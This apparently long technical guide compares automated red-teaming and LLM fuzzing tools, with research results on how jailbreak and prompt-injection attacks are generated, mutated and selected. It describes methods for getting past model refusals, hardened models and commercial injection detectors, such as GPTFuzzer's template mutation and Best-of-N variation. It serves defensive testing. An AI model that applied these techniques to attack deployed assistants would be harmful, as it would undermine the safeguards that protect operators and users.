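| Judging the replies | Promptfoo's servers receive the attack, the reply and the grading criteria | The developer's OpenAI account does the work |
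| Usage statistics | Promptfoo collects them unless the developer turns them off | Promptfoo collects them unless the developer turns them off |

The exceptions matter for the shop because the e-commerce plugins, indirect injection, and two of the three access-control plugins that NVISO chose all require Promptfoo's servers. Two of the three strategies that Promptfoo uses by default also require them, so a developer who supplies a key and changes nothing else will probably still send the description of the application to Promptfoo. The custom-policy plugin isn't on the company's list of exceptions.

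Anyone who reads a description good enough to produce strong attacks also learns a lot about how to attack the shop. If a leak test succeeds while Promptfoo's servers are judging the replies, those servers receive the leaked data. The shop should therefore test with invented customers.

Developers can turn off remote generation, but they lose the tests that depend on it. Promptfoo warns that this setting doesn't cut the tool off from the network, and it sells an enterprise version for customers who need full network isolation. Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, though the tool remains open source under the MIT licence.

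### Giskard: from a description to requirements

To use Giskard's scan, the developer wraps the application in a short Python function and gives it a name and a description. For several kinds of problem, such as harmful content or the disclosure of sensitive information, the scan takes an extra step before generating attacks, using a language model to turn the description into requirements that the application should meet.

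For the shop, one requirement might be that the assistant must never reveal one customer's order details to another. The model then writes inputs that could make the assistant break this requirement, such as a message from someone who says they are collecting a parcel for a neighbour. Giskard sends these inputs to the application, and a judge model uses the requirement and each exchange to decide whether the assistant met it. Not all of Giskard's tests work this way. Its prompt injection test, for example, uses prepared attacks.

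The main attraction is that the requirements are readable. When Giskard reports a failure, the developer can see which rule the judge applied and check whether the shop actually has it. That makes the result easier to dispute than a bare score for "information disclosure".

But the attack and the verdict depend on the same requirement. If the description leaves out the 30-day limit, the model is unlikely to write a requirement about it, so Giskard probably won't test it. The model could also invent a rule that the shop doesn't have, such as a ban on discussing competitors' prices. Giskard would then try to make the assistant break that rule and report a harmless answer as a failure. Reading the requirements before the results would catch both mistakes.

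The original scan also sends only single messages, so it can't carry out attacks that build over several turns. Giskard's third version is a rewrite for agents. Its basic unit is a scenario, a conversation of one or more turns with checks the developer attaches. Some checks are ordinary code, such as a search for an invented customer's order number, and others use a judge model to apply a rule. For the shop, a scenario could have a customer ask about returns, mention a late parcel and then demand a refund, with a check after each reply.

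Scenarios suit an assistant with tools much better, but the developer has to choose what should happen and what would count as a failure, whereas the model generates the requirements in the older scan. When the rewrite was first released, the automatic scan was still part of the older version, so a team that wanted both had to use two libraries.

### DeepTeam: a menu of vulnerabilities and attacks

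DeepTeam divides the work much as Promptfoo does, but calls the two parts vulnerabilities and attacks. A vulnerability is a kind of failure, such as leaking personal data, and an attack is a way of provoking it. Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework* lists more than 50 vulnerabilities and more than 20 attack methods.

To use DeepTeam, the developer writes a function that passes a message to the application and returns the reply, then chooses vulnerabilities and attack methods. DeepTeam writes a basic test for each chosen vulnerability and strengthens it with a chosen attack method. A judge model scores each reply 0 or 1 and gives reasons, and the share of 1s is the pass rate for that vulnerability.

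For the shop, the developer might pick unauthorised access to records as the vulnerability and combine it with an attack in which the sender claims authority. DeepTeam could then produce a message from someone who says they manage the warehouse and need a customer's address. Another method applies emotional pressure. Some methods use a conversation of several turns, including DeepTeam's own version of Crescendo. To test the return limit, the developer has to define a custom vulnerability, which takes a few lines.

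DeepTeam can also select vulnerabilities and attacks for each category of a published risk list that the developer names, such as OWASP's or the AI risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. Promptfoo has similar presets. These presets are convenient for a team that has to report against one of these lists, but a pass in a category means only that the assistant passed the tests the tool's developers chose for it. DeepTeam uses the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications, although OWASP has since published a 2026 edition.

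Confident AI doesn't ask for a description of the application, on the grounds that malicious users won't have one either. This argument is weak because a malicious user can read the return policy on the shop's website and spend an afternoon finding out what the assistant can do. A description gives the attacker model this information in seconds. The judge needs it too, as the refund example shows.

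If the description given to the attacker model includes details that no outsider could learn, such as the names of internal functions, the model starts with an advantage over most real attackers. This helps find faults, but the success rate may then exaggerate how easily a stranger could exploit them.

### When a tailored attack is worth the trouble

Two runs can differ even when the application hasn't changed, because the attacker model writes new messages each time. Suppose an attack gets a late refund in 20% of conversations, and the developer rewrites the system prompt and runs five new conversations. Even if the new prompt made no difference, the attack would fail in all five with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so a few conversations without a refund are poor evidence of a fix.

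Running more conversations helps, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list estimating how often a failure occurs as one reason to automate tests. Keeping the attacks that worked also helps and takes fewer resources. Promptfoo saves its generated tests in a file that the developer can run again, and one of its strategies adds earlier failures to later runs. The shop can then reuse a tailored attack as a prepared one after every change. Multi-turn attacks are harder to replay, because the assistant may answer the first message differently and the rest of the saved conversation may no longer make sense.

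Attacker models may also refuse to write attacks, because developers train most commercial models not to produce hostile or harmful text. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT can use uncensored versions of models such as GPT-4, but few teams have access to those. Promptfoo warns that some providers, including Anthropic, may disable the accounts of users who generate harmful test cases. It also rates attacks from locally run models as generally low in quality. If a tool fails to detect a refusal, it may send the refusal to the target as an attack, and the target would pass without having been tested.

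This should be less of a problem for the shop than for a company testing for weapons advice. A customer who exaggerates a complaint to get a refund is an ordinary character, and most models will probably write that customer's messages.

Cost is less of a concern for a single shop. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a limit of 10,000 probes a month for Promptfoo's free edition. That is far more than the 40 starting messages in the example, though multi-turn strategies use up the allowance faster. Promptfoo applies its usage limits even to developers who run the models themselves.

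In return, the shop gets tests of its own rules. Promptfoo states that multi-turn attacks routinely add 70–90% more successes, but it publishes no experiment behind that figure, so the figure is best treated as the company's opinion. The case for tailoring tests doesn't depend on it. To test how the assistant handles a refund on a three-month-old order or a manager's exception code, somebody has to write down what the assistant may do and what it must refuse. A shop that can't do this will get poor tests from any of these tools, and it probably hasn't given its assistant clear instructions either.

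## How fuzzing differs from scripted testing

Fuzzing generates many test inputs by automatically varying a few starting inputs, often guided by earlier results. Scripted testing uses inputs fixed in advance, and results don't change later tests. Most of garak's probes are scripted, although its buffs add some variation. The difference matters when choosing a tool because some tools called fuzzers only run scripted tests.

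### Fuzzing ordinary software

Suppose the shop's website lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods, and a program reads each file. A tester gives a fuzzer one valid photograph, called the seed. The fuzzer randomly changes some of the photograph's bytes, a change called a mutation, and passes the new file to the program. It does this thousands or millions of times. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file that caused the crash so that a developer can find the bug. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) dates fuzzing to 1990.

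A crash is a convenient signal because nobody has to interpret it. But crashes are rare, and the program will reject most damaged photographs at its first check. Many fuzzers therefore also measure coverage, meaning which parts of the program's code ran. AFL keeps a mutated file as a new seed if it made the program run code that no earlier file had reached, even if nothing crashed. One mutation might get past the check on the file's header, and a mutation of that file might then reach a bug in the code that reads colours.

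Google (2023) had a language model write a new fuzz target for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A fuzz target is a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. With the new target, the fuzzer found a known vulnerability in code that fuzzing had not previously covered. Google took this as a sign that covering more code would expose more flaws.

### What is missing with a language model

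When an attack on the shop's assistant works, the assistant writes a polite message confirming the refund, which looks much like any other reply. It doesn't crash, so a fuzzer for language models needs a judge to identify which inputs succeeded.

Code coverage doesn't help a fuzzer test a language model, because the model runs nearly the same code whether a customer asks about opening hours or tries to steal someone's order history. Coverage would be almost complete after the first message. A tester with full access to the model could record its internal activity instead, but a shop that rents its model from a provider sees only the replies. A fuzzer could in principle track the ordinary code around the model, for example by recording when a message first triggers the refund function, but the fuzzers described below look only at the text of the reply.

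Losing coverage is probably the bigger problem, because coverage measures partial progress. If a fuzzer's only feedback is that each of a thousand messages failed, it can't rank them by how close they came to succeeding.

Mutation is also harder, because random bytes soon turn a sentence into gibberish, while a photograph with a few changed bytes is often still readable. Yu and colleagues argue that the mutations used on ordinary software would produce nonsense that is unlikely to jailbreak a model.

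### Random changes can still work

Milder random changes are surprisingly effective. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and generated up to 10,000 versions of each by scrambling letters, randomly changing capitals and altering some characters. The requests stayed readable. The method sends one version after another until a reply is harmful or the versions run out. The variation is unguided because a failed version has no influence on the next.

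At least one altered version of the request worked for 78% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% of those to GPT-4o. A single try with the original wording worked on Claude only 0.6% of the time. Part of the gain comes from trying so often, but the changes also matter. With 500 tries per request, the success rate on each of three models was at least 3.5 times as high with the changes as with the original text resent.

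Like garak's hit@k, these percentages count a request as a success if any try worked. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated the method on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 versions of each request. A judge model rated 26,946 of the 795,000 versions as successful, or about 3.4%. Hughes and colleagues report 94% for a Llama model of the same size, but they count by request, so both figures can be right.

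Trying more versions of a prompt raises the success rate, but each additional version adds less. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate S after N versions roughly follows the curve −log S = a × N^(−b), where a and b depend on the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41% after 100 versions and 78% after 10,000, and a curve of this shape through both points gives about 62% after 1,000. They fitted such curves to the first 1,000 versions and predicted the final rates to within 4.6 percentage points on average. A company could use the same method to estimate how often a very persistent attacker would succeed, without paying for the full run.

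Successful messages are hard to reproduce, however. When Hughes and colleagues sent one again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. At that rate, a developer would have to send it 14 times for a 95% chance of seeing another harmful reply, so one replay without a harmful reply is no reason to dismiss a finding.

### GPTFuzzer's loop

GPTFuzzer gets round the problem of nonsensical mutations by having a language model write them. Its seeds are 77 jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online. Each template describes a scenario, such as a role for the model to play, and leaves a gap for a forbidden question. The loop runs as follows:

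1. GPTFuzzer chooses a template from its pool of seeds.
2. A language model mutates the template.
3. GPTFuzzer inserts the question into the gap.
4. It sends the complete message to the target.
5. A judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
6. If the attack worked, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise GPTFuzzer discards it.

The loop then starts again and continues until it has used up its allowance of queries or met another stopping condition. The model that writes the mutations has five instructions to choose from:

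- *Generate* writes a template in a similar style with a different scenario.
- *Crossover* combines two templates into one.
- *Expand* adds new material at the beginning. Yu and colleagues chose this position because models often failed to insert text in the middle when told to.
- *Shorten* makes the template more concise.
- *Rephrase* changes the wording and keeps the meaning.

In the experiments, ChatGPT did the mutating with its randomness turned up, so the same instruction could give a different result each time.

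GPTFuzzer keeps the question separate from the template, so it can find a template that works for many questions. This is valuable for testing a model's general defences but less useful for testing the shop's refund rule, because GPTFuzzer changes the scenario around a request for a late refund without changing the request itself. It is unlikely to find that the assistant gives way when a customer says the goods were faulty, which an attacker model might find within a few messages. The original version also sends only single messages.

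### The judge as a guide

A wrong verdict does lasting damage in a fuzzer, as it does in PyRIT's multi-turn loop, because the verdict decides which templates survive.

Yu and colleagues therefore trained their own judge. They sent ChatGPT 100 questions in each of the 77 templates, labelled the 7,700 replies by hand, and used most of them to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify replies. They counted a reply as a jailbreak if it contained the forbidden content, even with a warning, and as a refusal if it played the requested role but withheld the content.

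On the replies held back for testing, the judge was right 96% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 71% for a search for typical refusal phrases. It judged 1,540 replies in 37 seconds, while GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half. This made it fast enough for a loop in which every reply must be judged.

Even this judge could add mostly ineffective templates to the pool when real jailbreaks are rare. It caught 94% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the other replies. If 10 of 1,000 replies were real jailbreaks, close to the rate for the original templates against Llama 2, the judge would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 27 others. Roughly three in four of the templates added to the pool wouldn't work.

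The fuzzer should stop using some ineffective templates as their mutations fail. But if the judge keeps misclassifying a certain style of harmless reply as a jailbreak, the fuzzer will produce more and more templates that lead to that style.

### Choosing the next seed

GPTFuzzer could pick templates at random or take them in turn, but some work far better than others. It could also always pick the one with the best record, but then it might never try a better one that had an unlucky start. A standard compromise, known as UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each seed this score and picks the highest:

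score = r + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the seed's average reward so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen it, and N is the total number of rounds. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, r is the share of the seed's mutations that worked. The second term is a bonus for seeds the fuzzer has rarely chosen, and the constant c sets the bonus's weight.

Suppose the fuzzer has run 100 rounds with three seeds, and c is 0.5:

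| Seed | Average reward (r) | Times chosen (n) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 50 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.20 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.10 | 45 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The fuzzer chooses the second seed, although the first has worked twice as often, because five tries are too few to show that the second is worse. The bonus shrinks with each try, so if the second seed's average stayed near 0.20, the fuzzer would choose it about eight times before returning to the first. The fuzzer will rarely choose the third seed, which has done badly over 45 tries. With c below about 0.25, the fuzzer would have stayed with the first seed.

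### Two changes to the tree search

UCB can still get stuck. If one template succeeds early, the fuzzer may keep working on that template and its descendants and produce a hundred versions of the same role-play, which would be less useful to the shop than three different attacks.

Yu and colleagues therefore designed MCTS-Explore, a method based on Monte Carlo tree search. It arranges the templates in a tree, with the originals at the top and each successful mutation under its parent. To choose a seed, the fuzzer starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the best score, using nearly the same formula. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search continues until it reaches a template with no children, so it never again chooses a template that has produced a successful mutation, even if that template could produce more.

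With the first change, the fuzzer stops with probability p at each step down the tree and uses the template it has reached. If p is 0.1 and the line of descent has four templates, the fuzzer reaches the newest about 73% of the time (0.9³). Otherwise it uses one of the three older ones.

The second change reduces the reward for long lineages. When a mutation succeeds, the fuzzer subtracts a penalty for each step on the path from the root of the tree, but never lets the reward fall below a set minimum. With a penalty of 0.1 and a minimum of 0.2, a success worth 1 counts as 0.7 on a path of length three and 0.2 on a path of length nine. The fuzzer gives this reduced reward to every template on the path. Because a success deep in one family earns less, the fuzzer returns to that family less often and tries others more.

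Both changes favour variety over quick success. They suit a developer who wants to know how many different weaknesses the assistant has. Someone who needs only one working attack may do better with plain UCB.

### Learning which mutations work

GPTFuzzer scores seeds. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) adapts GPTFuzzer's loop to prompt injection and also scores the mutations. It tries to make an application reveal a secret or print a particular text, which is closer to what could go wrong in a shop than getting a model to give dangerous instructions.

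PromptFuzz begins with a preparation stage, in which it applies all five kinds of mutation to every seed and tests the results against several defences. With 50 seeds and 10 defences, that would take 50 × 5 × 10 = 2,500 queries. It then calculates a success rate, the share of queries that worked, for each seed and each kind of mutation. It keeps the best seeds, saves successful mutations as examples for the model that writes new ones, and uses the more successful kinds of mutation more often in the main stage.

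Preparation is worthwhile only if the main run is long enough to benefit from it. A team limited to 3,000 queries would have used most of them before the main run began.

Other projects have built GPTFuzzer's loop into larger toolkits. Dreadnode offers it as a ready-made attack alongside Crescendo and Tree of Attacks. PandaGuard's `panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer` package lets users limit the number of queries, successes, refusals and rounds.

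### FuzzyAI: one name for several methods

CyberArk (2024) released FuzzyAI in December 2024 and said the tool could jailbreak every major model tested. One success per model would make that true, so the claim is weak evidence of how often the attacks work.

To use FuzzyAI, a tester chooses a target, an attack method, a classifier to judge the replies, and one or more forbidden requests. The target can be a bare model or an application's web interface, so the shop could test its own chat service. *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click* (Shimony and Dvash, 2025) defines this kind of fuzzing as an automated way to generate and test hostile prompts. That definition is broad enough to include garak and Promptfoo as well.

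FuzzyAI's documentation from July 2025 lists 18 attack methods, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The table sorts them by what happens after an attempt fails. The sorting is inferred from the project's descriptions and the papers it cites, so the code may differ in places.

| What the attack does | FuzzyAI's attacks | After a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the request unchanged or in a set frame | Default, Please, Back To The Past, Thought Experiment, History/Academic framing, DAN, Many-shot | The result changes nothing |
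| Disguises or rewrites the request | ArtPrompt, ASCII Smuggling, WordGame, Taxonomy-based paraphrasing, Hallucinations | The result changes nothing, though a model may word a rewrite differently next time |
| Makes random variations | Best-of-N, Shuffle Inconsistency | The attack tries another variation |
| Uses the target's replies | Genetic, PAIR, Crescendo, ActorAttack | The replies affect the next message |

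Twelve of the 18 are therefore fixed transformations or one-off rewrites. The simplest, Please, adds the word "please" before and after the request. Shuffle Inconsistency is hard to classify because its description mentions only shuffling, but the attack may also use the model's replies to choose between shuffled versions.

The four attacks in the last row use replies in different ways. ActorAttack and Crescendo escalate gradually over a conversation. PAIR has an attacker model use the target's reply to improve the prompt. Only the genetic attack resembles GPTFuzzer, in that it mutates a population of inputs and has a rule for which ones survive. According to an earlier version of the project's page, *FuzzyAI Fuzzer*, this attack repeatedly modifies prompts to produce a suffix, which is text added after the request.

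*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) describes the method that FuzzyAI cites. The method starts with suffixes made of random tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. In each generation, it picks the more successful suffixes, combines parts of them and swaps some tokens at random.

Lapid and colleagues measure success by converting the target's reply and an example of the desired reply into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating how similar the two are. A reply can therefore get partial credit, which partly makes up for the fuzzer's lack of coverage. But similarity is an imperfect measure of success, because a reply can resemble the desired one by cheerfully agreeing to help, yet contain nothing harmful.

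The search also needs many queries. With 10 suffixes, 100 generations and 50 requests to test each suffix, it takes 50,000 queries, or 150,000 with 30 suffixes. At one query a second, the smaller search would take about 14 hours. The resulting suffixes make no sense to a reader but still work. Lapid and colleagues admit that a filter for improbable text might catch them.

A developer who runs FuzzyAI should check which attack is selected before calling the result fuzzing. Shimony and Dvash show how to run it in bulk with a file of harmful requests and the DAN role-play, which is scripted testing by the definition used here. The classifier matters too. The one in their demonstration checks for harmful content and would probably pass a friendly message granting a refund after 90 days. FuzzyAI lets users customise the classifier, so the shop could write one for its own refund rule.

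### Prompt Fuzzer and LLMFuzzer

The same two questions apply to other tools called fuzzers: does the tool create new inputs by variation, and do earlier results affect later ones?

Prompt Security's *Prompt Fuzzer* tests a system prompt with 15 kinds of attack, including role-play, encoded text and attempts to extract the prompt. It uses a model to adapt the attacks to the system prompt, and the developer can set how many different attack prompts it tries. For the shop, it could write attacks that mention orders and returns. Its documentation doesn't describe using earlier results to choose later attacks, except possibly for Self Refine, so it mostly does unguided variation.

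With Prompt Fuzzer, the developer provides the feedback. The tool gives a security score, and the developer can then rewrite the system prompt, try it in a chat window and run the tests again. This may well improve the prompt, but it changes the defence rather than the attacks. According to Prompt Security, a later version also accepts the user's own file of prompts and expected responses. Running that file is scripted testing.

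LLMFuzzer version 1.0.0 contains just two attacks, each with one fixed message. It sends both and searches the replies for set words. It doesn't mutate the messages or use earlier results, although its project page calls it the first open-source fuzzing framework designed for language models and advertises a wide range of fuzzing strategies.

One of the two attacks tests whether the model can decode a harmless greeting, and reports a vulnerability if it can. Most current models are capable of this, so they would fail the test without having shown any weakness. The developer has declared the project unmaintained, so there is little reason to use it now.

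### The four approaches compared

Attacker-model dialogue, as in PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, also uses feedback, but usually within one conversation. A guided fuzzer keeps successful templates and varies them in later conversations. PAIR falls between the two because it uses earlier replies, but its attacker model improves one prompt for one goal.

Tools can combine these approaches. For example, PyRIT's converters can add random changes to a scripted message or to one from an attacker model. The table therefore describes the method used in a particular run, regardless of the tool's name.

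| Approach | What is fixed | What feeds back | Repeatability | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted testing | Every message | Nothing | High, although the target's replies can vary | Messages times repeats, such as 100 × 5 = 500 in a garak probe |
| Unguided variation | The starting request and the kinds of change | At most, a success that ends the search | Low unless the tool saves the variations, and a saved success may often fail on replay | Up to 10,000 per request in Best-of-N |
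| Guided fuzzing | The first seeds, the kinds of mutation and the selection rule | Verdicts or similarity scores, which decide what to vary next | Low for the whole search, but the tester can replay saved templates | Set by the user, and 50,000 to 150,000 in the genetic search by Lapid and colleagues |
| Attacker-model dialogue | The objective and the limit on turns | The target's earlier replies in the conversation | Low, because both sides may answer differently next time | One per turn, so up to 10 for a ten-turn conversation |

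## What experiments on fuzzing found

Fuzzing takes many more queries than a prepared list of prompts, so it is only worth running if it finds failures that the list misses. Most experiments measured jailbreaks of models outside any application, and most were run by the fuzzer's developers. The most detailed ones date from 2023 to 2025 and used models that are now old, so their comparisons between methods are more useful than their success rates.

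### Variations on known jailbreaks

Before running GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues put 100 harmful questions into each of their 77 human-written jailbreak templates and sent the resulting prompts to three models. Against ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, the best template worked on 99 of the questions, so a fuzzer had little room to improve on it. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template worked on only 20 questions, and 47 of the 77 templates failed on all 100.

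GPTFuzzer then had a budget of 50,000 queries against Llama 2. It tried each new template on all 100 questions, so the budget covered 500 new templates. In the table, "best five" means the share of questions on which at least one of the five best templates worked.

| Templates | Queries | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 77 human-written templates | 7,700 | 20% | 47% |
| Fuzzing from all 77 | 50,000 | 60% | 87% |
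| Fuzzing from the five best | 50,000 | 57% | 96% |
| Fuzzing from the 30 that had worked at least once | 50,000 | 47% | 90% |
| Fuzzing from the 47 that had always failed | 50,000 | 53% | 93% |
| Fuzzing from all 77, with seeds picked at random | 50,000 | 37% | 55% |
| Fuzzing from all 77, with seeds picked by plain UCB | 50,000 | 55% | 81% |

The rise from 20% to 60% overstates the benefit of fuzzing. The human-written templates were tested with less than a sixth as many queries as the fuzzer used. Yu and colleagues also picked the best templates using the same 100 questions on which they reported the scores. Some templates will do well on those questions by luck, and there were 500 new templates to pick from, compared with 77 human-written ones.

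In a later test, Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer for 80,000 queries against all three models together, then tried its five best templates on 100 new questions and nine more models. At least one of the five worked on about 80% of the questions for Llama-2-70B, over 90% for Claude 2 and over 60% for GPT-4. The best human-written templates stayed below 20% on the Llama 2 models. Luck in selecting the templates therefore can't explain most of the gain. Extra attempts might explain some of it, because the fuzzer had tried more than 250 new templates by then and the human writers had no chance to add any.

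The 47 templates that had always failed gave the most useful result for anyone who relies on a prepared list. A scanner that ran only those templates would have reported that the model resisted every attack, yet a variation on them worked on 53 questions. For ChatGPT, only three templates had failed on every question, and GPTFuzzer turned them into one that worked on all 100. Yu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the model against some of these templates specifically, and that possibility is the main objection to published lists.

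GPTFuzzer needs far fewer queries when it starts from good seed templates. Yu and colleagues also tested it on the 46 questions that no human-written template had gotten Llama 2 to answer, attacking them one at a time with up to 500 queries each. Starting from the five best templates, GPTFuzzer got answers to all 46 in about 22 queries on average. Starting from the templates that had always failed, it got answers to 21 and needed about 359 queries on average.

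### How much the guidance adds

The last two rows of the table are a fairer test of guidance, because every version of the fuzzer had the same seeds and budget. Picking seeds by their past results instead of at random raised the best template's success rate from 37% to 55% with plain UCB and to 60% with the full method. The random version also had some guidance, since successful templates still joined its pool.

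The difference between 55% and 60% is too small to trust. Yu and colleagues give one figure for each version, and their other results look noisy. The seeds that had always failed produced a better top template than the seeds that had worked, probably by luck. Results also vary between repeated runs of other automated attacks. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, ran the same attacker against the same defence and model three times, with 30 attempts per run, and got success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%.

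Dropping bad templates sooner was a more important improvement. In *TURBOFUZZLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that GPTFuzzer wasted queries when they tried to use it at Amazon Web Services, because it tested each new template on every question. Their version, TurboFuzzLLM, drops a template after a run of failures on 10% of the questions. It also adds five mutations, including one that forbids typical refusal phrases, and learns which mutations suit which templates.

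The experiment compared the two fuzzers on 200 questions from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Both had 4,000 queries per target and used the same models for mutation and judging.

| Target | GPTFuzzer: success | TurboFuzzLLM: success | GPTFuzzer: queries per jailbreak | TurboFuzzLLM: queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 73 | 20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 35 | 14 |
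| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% | 57 | 10 |

The small budget accounts for much of the gap on GPT-4o. Although both fuzzers skipped questions on which an attack had already succeeded, 4,000 queries let GPTFuzzer test only 20 to 28 templates in full. With 20,000 queries, it reached 69%. With 4,000 queries, TurboFuzzLLM reached only 31% without its rule for giving up early, compared with 54% without its new mutations and 76% without its new ways of choosing seeds and mutations.

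An outside test supports this explanation. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran both fuzzers for 100 rounds on twelve open models and tested every new template on all 520 of their questions, so giving up early saved no queries. GPTFuzzer's best template had an average success rate of about 69%, and TurboFuzzLLM's about 68%. When they attacked 50 questions separately on Llama-2-7B, with at most 100 queries each, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 33 and GPTFuzzer on 15. TurboFuzzLLM therefore seems the better choice for a team with few queries, while a team with plenty may see little difference.

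Later fuzzers need even fewer queries. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) introduces one that reached a 90% success rate on Gemma-7B with a limit of 18 queries per request, compared with 62 for the best competing method.

The templates can also be reused. Goel and colleagues tried the ones TurboFuzzLLM had found on 100 new questions, without further fuzzing. For 95% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model, at least one template worked. The best single template worked on 69% to 91%. A team could therefore add the templates to its prepared list, as it can with tailored attacks.

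### Fuzzing for prompt injection

Yu and colleagues based their PromptFuzz experiments on data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions to protect an access code and try to get past other players' instructions. They used GPT-3.5 as the model and tested 150 of these defences in each of two tasks: extracting the code and making the model print a set phrase. A simple text search can check whether either attack worked, so these results depend much less on a fallible judge than the jailbreak results do.

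PromptFuzz started from 80 human-written attacks and could make up to 150,000 queries per task, which cost about $30. A version of GPTFuzzer adapted to prompt injection had the same budget. The fuzzers' results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Extraction: defences broken by the best prompt | Extraction: defences broken by any prompt | Set phrase: defences broken by the best prompt | Set phrase: defences broken by any prompt |
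|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 human-written attacks | 20.7% | 74.7% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Adapted GPTFuzzer | 35.3% | 80.0% | 52.7% | 94.7% |
| PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 92.9% | 75.3% | 98.5% |

PromptFuzz's best prompt broke three to four times as many defences as the best human-written one. That matters to an attacker who wants one prompt that works on many targets. The shop has one application and can run the whole list against it, so the share of defences broken by at least one prompt is more relevant. The 80 human-written attacks already did well by that measure, with only 12,000 queries per task.

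But they left 38 defences unbroken in the extraction task and 30 in the other. Yu and colleagues ran PromptFuzz on only those defences, and it broke about 26 of the 38 and 29 of the 30. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that varying the attacks finds failures that a fixed list misses. Even if the shop's assistant had withstood all 80 attacks, variations of them might still have broken it.

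Yu and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 to resist injection and attacked it again. The best human-written attack then broke fewer than 5% of the defences in either task, but PromptFuzz still broke more than 40%. When Goel and colleagues trained Gemma 7B to refuse the attacks that had worked on it, TurboFuzzLLM's success rate fell from 100% to 26%. The training helped a great deal in both cases, but another round of fuzzing was still needed to find the remaining weaknesses.

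Yu and colleagues submitted PromptFuzz's top prompts to two commercial services that detect prompt injection. The services caught at least 95% of the prompts that PromptFuzz had found against the original model. But 40% to 90% of the prompts it had found against the hardened model got through, depending on the service and the task. After changing the model, the shop should therefore fuzz its assistant again with its filters switched on.

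### Equal budgets

Most of these comparisons give the fuzzer more queries than the human-written list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to correct this by giving every method the same query budget against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its system uses a language model to write attacks for six kinds of failure, then mutates the attacks and keeps those that work or add variety.

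| Method | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 |
| Three human experts | 12 |
| Published templates | 18 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 23 |
| The new system | 47 |

This suggests that automated search can beat a fixed list without extra queries, but it is weak evidence that mutation itself helps. The count without mutation is 35 in one of the paper's tables and 42 when inferred from another. Both are well above the 18 for templates, so most of the advantage seems to come from having a model write new attacks.

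The results also call for caution because Wei and colleagues never clearly state the size of the shared budget. Giving people and software the same number of queries is a strange way to compare them, since an expert may spend several minutes on each prompt. The findings also vary in seriousness. In one example of "data exfiltration", the model made up realistic personal details, which would not be a leak for the shop.

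In tests of the system's settings, doubling the limit from 1,000 attack prompts to 2,000 raised the number of findings only from 47 to 49. Without the requirement to cover all six kinds of failure, the system still produced 44 findings, but they covered just two of the six kinds. A fuzzer that simply maximises successes may therefore keep finding the same sort of problem.

Counting queries to the target also leaves out the tokens used to write the attacks. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in the search for better computer programs, in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. Evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best attempts as a guided fuzzer does, had used about six times as many tokens as asking a model for independent attempts. Once they matched the tokens and removed results that exploited flaws in the scoring, its lead shrank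 to 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The figure may differ for red teaming, but GPTFuzzer's mutations also use tokens that a query count doesn't include.

Guided variation can also perform worse than other automated methods. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compares one form of it, evolutionary search, with a small attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, allowing each 260 queries. Against GPT-5-nano, the trained attacker succeeded in 36.6% of banking tasks and evolutionary search in 13.9%. The comparison may understate how well evolutionary search can work, because the original version used a much stronger model to write its variations and had 800 queries.

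### Tests on newer models

In *Open, Closed and Broken*, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested three chat models and a content filter, all released in 2024 or 2025. The researchers made 100 random variations of each of four questions about weapons by adding phrases, repeating key words and removing others. The most resistant chat model gave harmful information in reply to 1% to 4% of the variations, depending on the question. The commercial model did so for 5% to 16% of the variations on three questions and 90% on the fourth.

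Every chat model failed on all four questions if one successful variation counts as a failure, as it did in Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N tests. Unit 42 gives no success rate for the original questions, so the gain from varying them is unclear. The 90% may mainly reflect that the model didn't treat that question as dangerous. The content filter classified at least 97% of the variations as harmless, though random deletions may have removed the harmful meaning from some of them.

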